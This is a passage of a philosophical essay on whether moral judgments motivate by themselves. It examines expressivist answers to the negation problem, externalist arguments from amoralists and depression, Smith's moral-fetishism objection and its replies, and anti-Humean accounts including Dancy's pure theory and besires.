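Negation raises a problem for expressivists. In Gibbard's 2003 version of the theory, a complete plan settles every choice, so a plan that does not rule out lying is a plan to lie. "Lying is not wrong" and "not lying is wrong" are then compatible with exactly the same plans, so the theory cannot distinguish permission to lie from an obligation to lie. Dreier proposes letting complete plans include indifference, so that someone can decide that either option will do, which differs from not having decided. Expressivists would still have to explain this difference without appealing to a belief that both options are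 permissible.

Even with the repair, the sets only describe which states of mind have to conflict. Gibbard represents the negation of a judgment by all the pairs outside its set, and so stipulates that the two states of mind disagree. Schroeder objects that this gives us no reason to think that a suitable state of mind exists or that it would clash with disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a moral realist could use the same sets, treating the second member of each pair as a possible moral truth instead of a plan. The logic works equally well on either interpretation, so its success can't show that Ana's judgment is a plan rather than a belief.

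### Schroeder's "being for"

Schroeder's own solution is that expressivists should divide disapproval into a general attitude and a property, as we do with ordinary belief. Thinking that grass is green consists of a general attitude, belief, and a property, being green, and the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green" goes between them. If thinking grass green were a single attitude with no parts, "believing-green", we would have nowhere to put the "not".

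He calls the general attitude "being for". It is a positive attitude towards doing something, and a person who has it tends to do that thing, other things being equal. Disapproving of murdering might then consist in being for blaming people for murdering. The sentence "Jon is for blaming for murdering" has three places for "not". If Jon is not for blaming for murdering, he does not think murdering is wrong. If he is for not blaming for murdering, he thinks murdering is not wrong. If he is for blaming for not murdering, he thinks not murdering is wrong, so murdering is obligatory. On this account, "murdering is wrong" and "murdering is not wrong" conflict because they express the same attitude towards incompatible things, blaming for murdering and not blaming for it.

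The lying inference follows. Let A stand for blaming for lying and B for blaming for getting one's little brother to lie.

1. Someone who accepts "lying is wrong" is for A.
2. Someone who accepts the conditional is for doing either not-A or B.
3. Someone who accepts both premises is therefore for doing A together with either not-A or B.
4. Someone who denies the conclusion is for not-B.
5. Nobody can do A, do either not-A or B, and also do not-B.

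It is therefore inconsistent to accept the premises and deny the conclusion, provided that being for, like belief and intention, is an attitude that it is inconsistent to have towards incompatible things. This holds whatever A and B are, so the inference is valid because of its form. The account is a considerable achievement because it gives the state of mind that each complex moral sentence expresses, and not only the conflicts that state must have.

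It is less clear that the solution preserves the explanation of motivation. If Ana thinks that not giving is wrong, she is for blaming people who don't give. This gives her a motive to blame herself or others, but internalism requires a motive to give. Schroeder says that "avoiding" could replace "blaming for". But if avoiding an act just means not doing it, then being for not avoiding whistling is being for whistling, and the view again fails to distinguish permission from obligation. The activity that solves the negation problem has to differ from simply doing or not doing the act, so the judgment is not quite the motive it was supposed to be. *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem* recommends adding the missing structure as a quantifier, a word such as "all" or "some", instead of placing an activity between the attitude and its object, and claims that this fits internalism better.

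Sentences that mix moral and non-moral claims create a greater difficulty. "Murder is wrong and grass is green" is inconsistent both with "murder is not wrong" and with "grass is not green". If sentences can be inconsistent only by expressing the same attitude towards incompatible things, all three must express the same attitude. Schroeder concludes that expressivists have to treat ordinary belief as a form of being for. To believe that grass is green would be to be for proceeding as if grass is green. This account needs a further complication, because being for not proceeding as if grass is green differs from being for proceeding as if it isn't. Schroeder therefore gives every belief two parts. Woods finds the result clunky and notes that it has trouble with words such as "might". *Against Being For* (2022) argues that the theory of belief fails.

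This result is odd for anyone trying to resolve the conflict between the three claims. Expressivists typically deny that moral judgments are beliefs because they think beliefs, unlike desires, cannot motivate us. If belief is itself a practical attitude, a tendency to proceed in some way, that contrast disappears, and so does the reason to deny that Ana's judgment is a belief. Schroeder notes this tension. He recommends the theory to expressivists as their best option, but he is not an expressivist and doesn't think the theory is true.

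### Whether the clash needs explaining

Many expressivists would rather reject Schroeder's demand for an explanation. Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, point out that everyone has to take some kind of inconsistency as basic. Schroeder assumes that two beliefs, or two intentions, are inconsistent when their contents are incompatible. Wondering is different, since Jon can wonder whether it will rain and also wonder whether it won't. According to a review of *Being For* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder has no explanation of this difference and relies on the examples being obvious. But there are also obvious cases in which different attitudes clash, such as believing something while wondering whether it is so.

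Incurvati and Schlöder start from assent and dissent, the attitudes we express by answering "yes" and "no" to a question, and take it as basic that they conflict. They explain the meaning of words by the inferences people may draw with them. From assent to "grass is not green", one may infer dissent from "grass is green". From assent to "lying is wrong", one may infer disapproval of lying, and from disapproval of lying, one may infer assent to "lying is wrong". So "wrong" is an ordinary word that can be negated and used in "if" clauses, and the rules for its use link it to disapproval. *Reasoning with Attitude* (2023) develops the theory at book length.

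This seems a fair answer to the charge that expressivists take too much for granted, since a single clash between assent and dissent replaces Horgan and Timmons's endless list. But it again loosens the connection between moral judgment and motivation. Incurvati and Schlöder say their rules determine which attitudes people are committed to having, and that people sometimes fail to draw the inferences. Someone may assent to two claims and never put them together. Presumably Ana could also assent to "not giving is wrong" and fail to disapprove of not giving. She would be making a mistake, but she would still have made the judgment. This supports a conditional internalism, and it means that her judgment is no longer identical with the attitude that moves her.

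Woods concludes that Schroeder has shown that his opponents have more to explain, but not that they cannot explain it. Woods also concludes that expressivist theories of meaning have "barely left their infancy". Some cognitivists may have the same extra explaining to do. *Who Is Afraid of the Logical Problem in Meta-Ethics?* (2022) argues that the same logical problem is as pressing for certain constructivists, who think that moral statements are true or false.

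### Judgments that combine a belief and a desire

Hybrid expressivists, of whom Michael Ridge is the most prominent, use belief to explain the logic of moral judgments and desire to explain how they motivate. On a simple version, Ana's judgment that lying is wrong combines disapproval of acts that have some feature, such as harming others, with the belief that lying has that feature. The feature may vary from person to person, so a utilitarian's judgment contains a belief about total happiness and a Kantian's contains a belief about something else.

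The logic then looks easy to explain. Ana's judgment that lying is not wrong would combine the same disapproval with the belief that lying does not harm others. If she also judged that lying is wrong, her beliefs would contradict each other. In the lying inference, the disapproval would again stay the same, and the beliefs would be that lying harms others, that if lying harms others then so does getting your little brother to lie, and that getting your little brother to lie therefore harms others. According to *Expression and Guidance*, Ridge's theory arguably matches Schroeder's in scope while departing less from orthodox theories of meaning.

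Bex-Priestley and Gamester object in *Sidestepping the Frege-Geach Problem* that a contradiction between the beliefs inside two moral judgments doesn't show that the judgments contradict each other, because a moral judgment and the belief inside it can differ in truth: one can be true while the other is false. Their example is Connie, a consequentialist who disapproves of acts that fail to maximise utility and believes that lying fails to do so. Suppose lying does maximise utility, but the correct moral theory is Kantian and forbids lying. Connie's belief about utility is then false, but her judgment that lying is wrong is true. Hybrid expressivists have to allow this, because they do not want moral truth to depend on what Connie happens to disapprove of.

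The objection is a good one, but hybrid expressivists can still explain why nobody can accept "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" together without having contradictory beliefs. Bex-Priestley and Gamester themselves suggest approaching the problem indirectly, by explaining what it is to think that two moral sentences are inconsistent. On their account, it is to think that the sentences cannot both be true.

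Other philosophers, such as Daniel Boisvert, accept that a moral judgment is true whenever the belief in it is true, but say that moral words also convey a fixed attitude, much as slurs convey contempt. This accounts for the logic of moral judgments, but it makes the view a form of cognitivism. The view also has trouble with reports of what other people think. If Ana's brother says "Ana thinks lying is wrong", we take him to be attributing disapproval to Ana. But when someone uses a slur in reporting another person's belief, we generally take the contempt to be the reporter's own.

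In one sense, hybrid views keep the advantage on motivation. Nobody can make the judgment without having the desire, and the desire and the belief together move a person in the way Humean psychology describes. In the version Suikkanen outlines, based on Ridge, Ana wants to be a certain kind of improved version of herself and believes that such a person would want her to give, so it is easy to see why she would want to give.

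An externalist, however, would describe her in almost the same way, except that hybrid expressivists count the general desire as part of the judgment. Both agree that a person could have the belief without the desire, and they disagree mainly about whether to call the belief alone a moral judgment. A pure expressivist makes the bolder claim that the judgment consists only of the attitude. Woods similarly wonders how much of non-cognitivism's original appeal survives when the theory relies so heavily on belief. He adds that a cognitivist could say that moral sentences state beliefs and that people also use them in conversation to convey attitudes.

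### Indifference, error and disagreement

Some people call an act wrong and feel nothing. An expressivist can say that the sentence is suited to express disapproval even when the speaker has none, as one can say "I'm sorry" without regret. Someone who repeats her parents' moral opinions may be in this position. An expressivist can also say that depression hides Ana's disposition to give without removing it. But neither reply allows for an amoralist who sincerely makes a moral judgment and has no such attitude, so pure expressivists have to deny that such people exist.

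Moral error seems harder to explain if moral judgments are not beliefs. On a minimal theory of truth, though, if Connie thinks stealing is wrong, calling that opinion false amounts to saying that stealing is not wrong, which expresses the speaker's own moral attitude. Blackburn's wider project, which he calls quasi-realism, is to "earn the right" in this way to speak as if moral judgments were true.

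Expressivists need a further explanation of doubt about one's own judgment. When Ana worries that her answer is wrong, they might say, she worries that she would stop approving of giving if she knew more or thought more clearly. This explains most doubts well, but it doesn't explain how Ana could wonder whether even her clearest thinking would leave her mistaken. Smith points out that because we revise our moral judgments to make them more general and coherent, non-cognitivists must also hold that there is rational pressure to revise desires in the same way. They cannot treat desires as beyond rational criticism, as a stricter follower of Hume might.

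Stevenson and Gibbard both argued that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. If Ana intends that the family sell a house and her brother intends that they keep it, they disagree even if they agree about every fact. Gibbard's plans extend the idea to other people's choices, because they cover what to do in circumstances the planner may never face. Ana's brother can plan what to do if he had her income and obligations, and that plan can conflict with hers.

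But her brother may have no objection to giving and think only that keeping the money would not be wrong. He then has no intention that conflicts with hers. He just tolerates what she disapproves of. To count this as disagreement, expressivists must either appeal to a clash between tolerance and disapproval, which Schroeder found unexplained, or adopt one of the theories that loosen the connection between judging and being moved.

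## Second option: moral judgments do not motivate by themselves

Externalists hold that moral judgments do not motivate by themselves. In their view, Ana's conclusion that she ought to give is an ordinary belief, and it moves her only because she also has a separate desire, such as the desire to do what is right. Externalists can therefore accept both cognitivism and Humean psychology, and they have no special difficulty explaining what moral words mean inside longer sentences.

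Zangwill (2006) explains in *The indifference argument* that the desire is separate because the person would have it even without that particular belief. Someone who wants to be better off may buy a travel pass because she believes it is a good investment. She needs some beliefs to have this desire, since she has to know what money is, but she would have it even if she had never thought about travel passes.

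Externalists disagree about which desire motivates people to act on their moral judgments. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks it is a desire to be moral. Peter Railton appeals to people's concern to be able to justify their conduct from a more impartial standpoint, and to their everyday motives. David Brink, following Hume, suggests that sympathy may be a deep feature of human psychology. If so, nearly everyone would have some desire to do what morality requires, although nothing guarantees it.

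### People who judge and do not care

The main argument for externalism is that amoralists seem possible. Bromwich's *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* retells Svavarsdóttir's example of Patrick. Virginia, who has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger, meets Patrick, who could help such a stranger at no apparent risk but has not tried. When she appeals to his compassion, he wearily replies that he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. She tells him that helping is his moral obligation and a matter of fighting enormous injustice. He readily agrees but still cannot be bothered. He says the burden of helping is not the issue, and he later shows no regret.

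Richard Joyce designed a more extreme case to rule out the possibility that the amoralist never learned what moral words mean. Eugenie, a character from the Marquis de Sade, is well brought up and has a sensitive moral sense until two libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is repelled by what she calls good. Many philosophers find her implausible. Externalists can make their argument without her, however, because it requires only someone who is indifferent to what she judges good.

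Zangwill thinks invented characters are weak evidence about human nature, so he uses real people as examples. On holiday he met a reflective, articulate mercenary who insisted that his work really was wrong, not just conventionally called wrong, but who cared more about looking after himself. Zangwill also says that he cares less about morality before his morning coffee than later in the day. He credits the general argument to Philippa Foot and regrets that she later gave it up, calling it "a bad mistake".

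Zangwill argues that the strength of a moral belief does not fix the strength of the desire that goes with it. If it did, two people who were equally sure that killing for money is wrong would have equally strong desires not to do it, and nobody could come to care less without also becoming less sure. Ordinary life suggests that people's desires can vary in both of these ways. Zangwill distinguishes this variation from cases in which another motive is stronger. Foot described hosts who know they should not give their guests too much to drink and do it anyway. They may care about morality as much as anyone, but care more about being good hosts.

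Internalism as defined here requires only some motivation, so neither a mercenary who cares a little nor Zangwill before his coffee is a counterexample. These examples still count against internalism indirectly. An externalist can say that the separate desire to be moral is stronger in some people than in others, which explains why people with the same moral beliefs care to different degrees. An internalist who thinks that judgment guarantees only a minimum of motivation needs another source for any motivation beyond that. Once we have that other source, it is less clear what we need the guaranteed minimum to explain.

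### People who lose all drive

Michael Stocker (1979) and Alfred Mele (1996) pointed to people who keep their moral views but lose all drive through depression or exhaustion, a state Mele calls listlessness. In Bromwich's example, a mother with postpartum depression firmly believes that it is wrong to neglect her baby but cannot bring herself to feed the baby regularly. Björklund and colleagues report that cases like hers, and like Ana's in her depression, led several internalists to add a condition to their view.

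These people differ from Patrick because depression can also stop people caring about their own future. The listless mother may have lost interest in her own welfare as well as her baby's. Her problem is with motivation in general, and an internalist can treat it as a breakdown in the normal connection between moral judgment and motivation. Smith does so, counting depression as a fact of ordinary moral experience that any good theory must allow for. He makes no such allowance for amoralists, who he says at best "try to make moral judgements but fail".

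Zangwill therefore thinks externalists make a tactical mistake when they rely on listlessness, which threatens only the unconditional version of internalism. The mercenary was neither depressed nor confused, so he is also a counterexample to the version that applies only to rational people, unless indifference to morality is itself irrational. Smith needs an argument to show that it is.

### Whether amoralists really make moral judgments

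R. M. Hare replied that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. When an amoralist calls an act "wrong", he means that other people call such acts wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosati gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence and remorsefully tells the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". Hare's description fits some people, and it might fit Patrick, who may be agreeing with Virginia only to end the conversation. It does not fit the mercenary, who drew the same distinction himself and said that he meant the word in its ordinary sense. An internalist who insists that the mercenary was unknowingly using inverted commas needs evidence besides the mercenary's lack of motivation.

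Bromwich challenges the examples differently, by questioning whether amoralists understand words such as "wrong". Externalists assume that they do, because amoralists apply these words to the same acts as everyone else. Bromwich borrows a case from the philosopher Tyler Burge to show that someone can use a word correctly without understanding it. Albert picks out sofas as reliably as we do, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most of them would collapse under any considerable weight, and that our memories of sitting on them are largely delusions. He doesn't understand what a sofa is, and an amoralist might likewise identify wrong acts without understanding what wrongness is.

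This helps internalists less than it seems to. Albert still has beliefs about sofas, which is why his theory of them is mistaken. If an amoralist is like Albert, she has moral beliefs but understands them badly, and the externalist argument requires only that she has them. Albert's confusion also shows in the strange things he says, whereas Patrick says nothing strange about morality.

Bromwich recognises this second difference and answers that internalists can draw on a separate theory to explain why a lack of motivation matters. Expressivists, for instance, hold that a moral judgment is a desire-like attitude, so they can say that Patrick has made no judgment because he lacks the attitude. This defence of internalism would be circular for anyone who became an expressivist partly because they accepted internalism, but not for someone who accepts expressivism for other reasons, such as the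 failure of every cognitivist theory.

Milevski argues in *The challenge of amoralism* for the stronger conclusion that nobody could meet the conditions for being an amoralist.

1. A true amoralist would have to make a sincere moral judgment, be competent with moral concepts, and be completely unmoved.
2. A sincere judgment expresses something that the speaker consciously accepts.
3. If a person has enough evidence to accept a moral claim, that evidence must either give her some motivation to act on it or compel her to admit that she does not really accept it.
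4. So a competent person who is completely unmoved has not made a sincere judgment.

Milevski supports the third step with a conversation in which Peter presents evidence that eating animal products is wrong, and Michael changes his mind. Michael then says that the evidence convinces him he should stop eating them but gives him no motivation at all to stop. Milevski finds Michael's statement as paradoxical as asserting something while denying that one accepts it, because in both cases the speaker seems to take conflicting attitudes to the same evidence.

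The third step is very close to internalism itself. Milevski rejects Hare's reply because it assumes what it sets out to prove, and he expects externalists to say the same about his own argument. He answers that they have no independent way to show that someone can accept a moral claim and be wholly unmoved, because we cannot observe that a motive is completely absent. People are poor judges of their own motives. In an example he takes from Mele, a psychiatrist feels an intense urge to sleep with a patient but hardly feels her stronger inclination not to.

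But a motive may be absent even if its absence is hard to show. Externalists can also explain why Michael's remark is puzzling. Nearly everyone cares about doing right, so we expect Michael to care too. Milevski also allows that an unmoved speaker might be surprised to learn that she had never accepted her own moral judgment. It is hard to see how she could have failed to notice this if, as he holds, accepting a claim is always conscious.

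### Whether either side can avoid assuming its conclusion

Svavarsdóttir tries to break the stalemate by asking which side bears the burden of proof. Internalists can explain Patrick's behaviour by saying that his judgment is not sincere or that a stronger motive outweighs the one it gives him. Externalists add the possibility that he is sincere and unmoved. That explanation is not obviously unreasonable, so anyone who rules it out in advance needs to argue for doing so.

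Bromwich replies with the case of Patrick's twin sister, Patricia. Virginia tells Patricia about the persecuted strangers and her obligation to help them, and Patricia agrees and joins in. An internalist can accept either that Patricia's judgment necessarily moved her or that a separate desire to be moral did, but an externalist must rule out the first explanation in advance. Bromwich concludes that the burden of proof depends on which twin we discuss.

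The two cases are not quite parallel, though. The disagreement about Patrick concerns his state of mind, and further facts about him could bear on it, such as whether he avoids people who remind him of the strangers. In Patricia's case, an externalist can agree that her judgment led her to help and deny only that it had to. No further facts about Patricia would settle that. Internalists have more to prove because their claim covers every possible person who makes a moral judgment, but that does not make it false. The externalist argument is also incomplete. A reviewer in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service objects that Svavarsdóttir shows only that other factors affect whether a judgment motivates, not that one of them must be a desire to be moral.

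Zangwill would treat the dispute as an ordinary search for the best explanation. He compares internalists with people who believe that all action is selfish, and who defend this theory against every apparent case of altruism by supposing a hidden selfish desire for which they have no evidence. If the mercenary says that he knows his work is wrong and doesn't care, his word is good but not conclusive evidence. Zangwill makes a similar allowance for cynics like Patrick, because cynicism is an opinion about how much morality matters, and some people who hold it care about morality in spite of themselves.

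An internalist may answer that the issue concerns the concept of a moral judgment, so evidence about particular people is irrelevant. Zangwill responds by defining two kinds of judgment, "yoral" judgments, which include motivation by definition, and "zoral" judgments, which do not. We can then ask which kind people actually make, a question that no definition can settle. This seems to be the best way for either side to argue without assuming its conclusion. The dispute becomes one about how often people resemble the mercenary and whether hidden motives explain anything about those who do. Surveys and studies of psychopaths have some bearing on the first question. Zangwill could find no quantitative research on the matter.

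### Smith's argument from good people

Smith's own argument against externalism concerns people who do care about morality. He asks why their motivation changes when their moral judgments change, and gives the example of a voter who has always supported a libertarian party.

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her moral judgment, her motivation reliably changes with it. If a friend convinces the voter that it is right to vote for the social democrats, she comes to want to vote for them.
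2. An internalist can explain this by the judgment itself. Whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational, and a strong-willed person is not.
3. An externalist has to explain it by the desires of good people.
4. The voter's old desire to vote for the libertarians cannot explain it. If judgment and motivation are only contingently connected, she could have changed her judgment and kept that desire.
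5. The externalist must therefore say that she had a desire to do whatever is right, which gave her a new aim once she had a new belief about what is right.
6. On this account, a good person wants to do particular right acts only as a means of doing what is right.
7. But good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their children and friends. To care only about doing what one believes right is "a fetish or moral vice".
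8. Externalism therefore gives a false account of good people.

The argument relies on an ambiguity in the phrase "wants to do what is right", which philosophers mark with the Latin terms *de re* (about the thing) and *de dicto* (about the description). In W. V. O. Quine's example, someone who says "I want a sloop" may have a particular boat in mind or may want any boat that fits the description. Similarly, a person may want *de re* to do acts that are in fact right, such as visiting a sick friend, perhaps for the friend's sake. Or she may want *de dicto* to do whatever fits the description "right", even with no idea which act that is.

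Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, points out that the second kind of desire must be completely general to play the role Smith gives it. The voter must desire that, if any act is right, she does it. A desire to do some right act or other would not be enough, because she could satisfy it with a single right act and then ignore every later change in her judgment.

Smith borrows his complaint from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the man has "one thought too many" if he needs to think both that she is his wife and that morality permits him to save his wife in such situations. Suppose Ana decides that she owes her money to a sick relative instead of to charity. According to Smith, the externalist has to say that she wants to help her relative only because helping is now the right thing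 to do. *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (Carbonell 2013) explains the worry by comparing such a person to a driver who switches to the left side of the road because the law has changed.

### Whether wanting to do right is a fetish

The sixth step is the easiest to resist. As both Svavarsdóttir and David Copp replied to Smith, a person who wants to do whatever is right can also want other things for their own sake. Ana may love her relative and also want to do right by him. Carbonell notes that Williams's phrase "one thought too many" does not fit the person Smith describes, because Williams's husband has two thoughts and Smith's good person has only the thought about rightness. A second thought is also not always a fault. If the husband could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he ought to ask whether he may save her.

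Smith could answer that this misses the cases he started from, in which someone has just changed her mind. She may not yet have any direct concern for her new aim, so the desire to do right has to move her by itself. Lillehammer's examples address such cases. In one, a man who has always thought that morality demands little comes to believe that he must sacrifice everything he has, perhaps even his life. If at first only his desire to do right makes him go through with it, nobody would call him a fetishist. Lillehammer adds that Smith's example of the man and his wife does not show otherwise, because it involves no change of moral judgment.

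Carbonell goes further and argues that direct desires ought to change slowly. Suppose the man in Lillehammer's example is devoted to watercolour painting and concludes that he must give it up. If his desire to paint vanished at once, we might doubt how committed he had been. His wish to do right lets him change his life while the older desire fades.

The same wish can be useful to people who have not changed their minds. Lillehammer describes a woman who is tired of her husband and, for the moment, indifferent to his feelings. She meets someone charming at a party, judges that an affair would be wrong because of what it would do to her husband, and goes home because she wants to do right. He also imagines a father who turns in his son for murder, knowing that the son will be executed. We would hardly think better of the father if he directly desired his son's death. Bosco (2025), in *Is De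 Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, reports a milder case from Jonas Olson, in which someone invites a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him miserable by leaving him out. Olson calls the general desire to do right a "safety device" for occasions when direct concern fails. Bosco adds that we do not usually consider the corresponding desire to do what is healthy or prudent fetishistic.

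Smith is still right that a person who never had any direct concerns would be a poor model of goodness. Svavarsdóttir agrees, and thinks that the desire to do right normally leads to such concerns. At first, Ana may want her money to reach people who need it as a means of doing what she thinks she ought to do. Later, she may want this for its own sake, even when she is not thinking about her duty. Olson thinks that a morally perfect person's direct desires would always be enough, whereas Carbonell doubts that this is true even of saints. Neither view implies that the general desire to do right is a vice.

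### The agent who does not know what is right

The desire to do right can also motivate someone who has not yet made a moral judgment. Carbonell describes a voter who wants to do right about the minimum wage but has learned that economists who care about the poor disagree about whether to raise it. She has no direct desire to vote either way, but she still cares about getting the vote right, so she looks for information and thinks hard about how to vote.

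Ana was in this position while reading about poverty. She had not yet concluded that she ought to give, so that judgment could not have motivated her inquiry. A direct concern for the poor would explain why she wanted to know which charities work, but not why she also asked whether she owed the money to her relative or was permitted to keep it. The natural explanation is that she wanted to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be.

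Internalists can accept this explanation, since their view allows that people have such a desire. But accepting it weakens Smith's argument considerably. If good people want to do right while they are still making up their minds, the desire can hardly be a vice, and they will presumably still have it afterwards. It can then explain why their motivation follows their judgment. There may still be a necessary connection between judgment and motivation, as internalists claim, but the behaviour of good people no longer gives us a reason to believe in it.

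Lillehammer also turns the charge of fetishism against Smith. According to Smith's principle, someone who came to believe that morality requires drowning all disabled babies at birth would be irrational if he felt no motivation to do it. Anyone ready to follow his moral judgments wherever they led would seem at least as fixated on morality as the person Smith criticises. The point is fair, but it also applies to externalists if they explain good conduct by a desire to do whatever is right, since that desire would also push a person to act on a monstrous judgment. Both sides therefore need good people to have direct concerns that can keep them from acting on a bad moral conclusion, as Huck Finn's friendship with Jim does.

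### Other explanations of the change in motivation

Externalists can also deny that a desire to do right is their only explanation. Lillehammer suggests that they may not need an explanation at all. Perhaps we don't call people good and strong-willed unless their motivation follows their judgment, and what makes it follow is a question for psychology. Alexander Miller similarly argues that if the connection between judgment and motivation is merely true by definition, internalism has no advantage in explaining why the two change together.

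Bosco sets out two more detailed accounts from James Dreier. In the first, a good person is "morally suggestible": when she comes to believe that an act is right, she tends to acquire a direct desire to do it. The voter would then want to vote for the social democrats for its own sake, not as a means of doing right. In the second, a good person wants to desire to do what is right. This wish produces further desires, which then no longer depend on it.

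*Motivational Internalism and The Second-Order Desire Explanation* objects that Dreier's second account turns into a form of internalism. The paper argues that rationality requires the higher desire because it makes a person's desires more unified and coherent, so any rational person would have some motivation to act on her moral judgments. This follows only if lacking the higher desire makes a person's desires less coherent. But the mercenary's desires may fit together perfectly well, and he doesn't want different ones.

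Dreier's accounts also differ in how much of Humean psychology they preserve. If Ana's wish to have the right desires helped produce her desire to give, an earlier desire contributed to the new one, as the strongest Humean thesis requires. If she is merely suggestible, her belief may have produced the desire without help from an earlier one. Lillehammer accepts that moral beliefs sometimes produce desires in this way, and insists only that a person need not be irrational when they don't. An externalist who agrees with him has given up the premise that expressivists need, that beliefs cannot produce desires by themselves. This externalist differs from many opponents of Humean psychology mainly in denying that any belief must produce a desire by itself.

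## Third option: some beliefs motivate

An externalist can allow that some moral beliefs produce desires on their own. Anti-Humeans go further and explain moral motivation in general by the power of beliefs to motivate, so they can accept both cognitivism and internalism.

Anti-Humeans disagree about how a belief could move anyone. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu divides the Humean position into two claims. The first is that action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and nothing else. The second is that reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from a desire. Some anti-Humeans attack the claim about reasoning, and others attack the claim about action.

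### Beliefs that produce desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we reach by thinking about what we have reason to do. A hungry man's desire to walk to the shop is motivated, but it comes partly from his hunger, as a Humean would expect. Nagel argued that some motivated desires do not come from an earlier desire at all.

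Nagel's main example was prudence. Suppose Ana learns she will be working in Italy next year. She knows she will then want to speak Italian, but for now the language bores her. She signs up for a class anyway. A Humean will say that she must already want her future to go well. Nagel agreed that we can attribute such a desire to her, because we attribute a desire for a goal to anyone who deliberately pursues it. But he denied that the desire explains why she signs up. In his view, she wants to prepare because she recognises that having a reason to speak Italian next year gives her a reason to prepare now.

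Nagel then extended the argument to other people. An altruist regards herself as one of many equally real people, much as a prudent person regards the present as one of many equally real times. If Ana's belief about her own future can make her want to learn Italian, her belief about a stranger's illness might make her want to pay for medicine, even if she feels no sympathy.

This account denies that reasoning must start from a desire. Whether it also implies that some beliefs necessarily bring desires with them depends on how reliable the process is. If it works only in rational people, Ana could become too depressed to prepare for Italy without losing any of her beliefs. Humeans can accept much of this. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2016) quotes Smith's remark that Humeans need not deny that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain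 desires. Their main disagreement with this account is about what produces the desire.

Prudence is not a decisive example, because nearly everyone has a standing concern for their own future, and it is hard to find someone who prepares for the future without it. Nagel has a stronger argument when he treats a person who lacks this concern as irrational, not just unusual in her tastes. But that supports a claim about what Ana ought to want, and a Humean can accept it while insisting that her standing concern is what gets her to the class.

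### Beliefs that motivate without a separate desire

Jonathan Dancy thought that even the new desire does not help to motivate action. According to the "pure theory" of his *Moral Reasons* (1993), two beliefs together move a person to act, one about how things are and another about how they would be if she acted. Ana believes that children are dying for lack of cheap medicine, and that fewer would die if she gave. The contrast between these beliefs moves her to give. Dancy accepted that she then wants to give, but he took wanting to be the state of being motivated, not part of what causes it.

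Dancy can therefore answer Smith's main argument for the Humean view. Smith reasoned that to have a motivating reason is to have a goal, that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and that such a state is a desire. Dancy can agree that everyone who is motivated has a desire, but reply that the argument does not show that the desire contributes to the motivation. The pure theory denies only that motivation needs a desire as a separate contributor.

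David Lewis's *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) begins with a case that seems to favour such a theory. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Lewis, who was defending the Humean view, replied that some desires are warm and others are cold. You have a warm desire to have Neiss as a colleague, but you also have a cold desire to hire the best candidate, and cold desires can move people too.

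The reply is reasonable, but it makes the Humean view harder to test. We can no longer infer from a lack of enthusiasm that you have no desire. The evidence for the cold desire is that you voted for Meane, but we would expect the same vote if your belief had moved you by itself.

Depression is a more serious difficulty for the pure theory. If Ana has the same two beliefs in May and in June, but they move her only in May, something besides the beliefs seems to make the difference, and a Humean will say it is a desire. Dancy distinguished states that can motivate by themselves from states that cannot exist without motivating, and claimed only that beliefs are of the first kind. Russ Shafer-Landau likewise holds that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but do not always do so. A struck match lights unless it is damp, and we don't usually count dryness as a second source of the flame. Good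 health may similarly be just a condition that allows Ana's beliefs to motivate her.

A Humean needs a reason to count what Ana has lost as a desire, and not just as a condition of this kind. One possible reason is that what she lost was directed at something in particular. If Ana stopped caring about strangers but still acted on her beliefs about her family, a missing desire would explain the difference better than a loss of good health, which would not explain it at all. General listlessness is no evidence of a missing desire of this sort, because it affects everything she might do. Zangwill's mercenary, who looked after himself well enough but cared little about the wrongness of his work, is therefore a harder case for the pure theory than depressed Ana.

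### Besires

A third way to make belief motivate is to identify it with a desire. According to *The Many Faces of Besire Theory* (Edwards 2011), J. E. J. Altham introduced the word "besire" for such a state in 1986, in an essay on the legacy of emotivism. A besire has to be a single state. If it were a belief and a desire that merely occurred together, each could occur without the other, and a Humean would have no objection. Someone who thinks that moral judgments are besires can accept that motivation needs a desire, and rejects only the claim that no belief is itself a desire.

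Smith at first dismissed besires as incoherent, because no single state could respond to contrary evidence both as a belief does and as a desire does. But the two halves of a besire have different contents, so combining them is not incoherent. Ana believes that giving is right and desires to give. She should keep both the belief and the desire when she learns that she has not yet given, and lose both if she learns that giving is not right.

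In 1994, Smith relied on the objection that one half can survive without the other. When Ana becomes depressed, she still believes that giving is right, but her motivation fades. If this can happen, the halves seem to have been two states all along.

One reply is that Ana's thinking has changed along with her motivation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anti-Humeans generally trace failures of motivation to failures of cognition. Perhaps depressed Ana can still repeat her conclusion but no longer fully appreciates what it means for a child to go without medicine. This explanation fits some cases, but it is less convincing when she can explain all of that as clearly as before and the only sign that she fails to appreciate it is that she doesn't act.

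A better reply is that one state has replaced another. A scarlet door that fades to pink is still reddish, but scarlet was not reddishness plus a separate ingredient. Similarly, Ana may first have a besire and later an ordinary belief with the same content. This reply answers the charge that besires must have parts, but it also means that someone can believe that giving is right and be unmoved. A defender of besires must then say either that depressed Ana no longer makes a moral judgment or that only some moral judgments are besires. The second answer gives up unconditional internalism.

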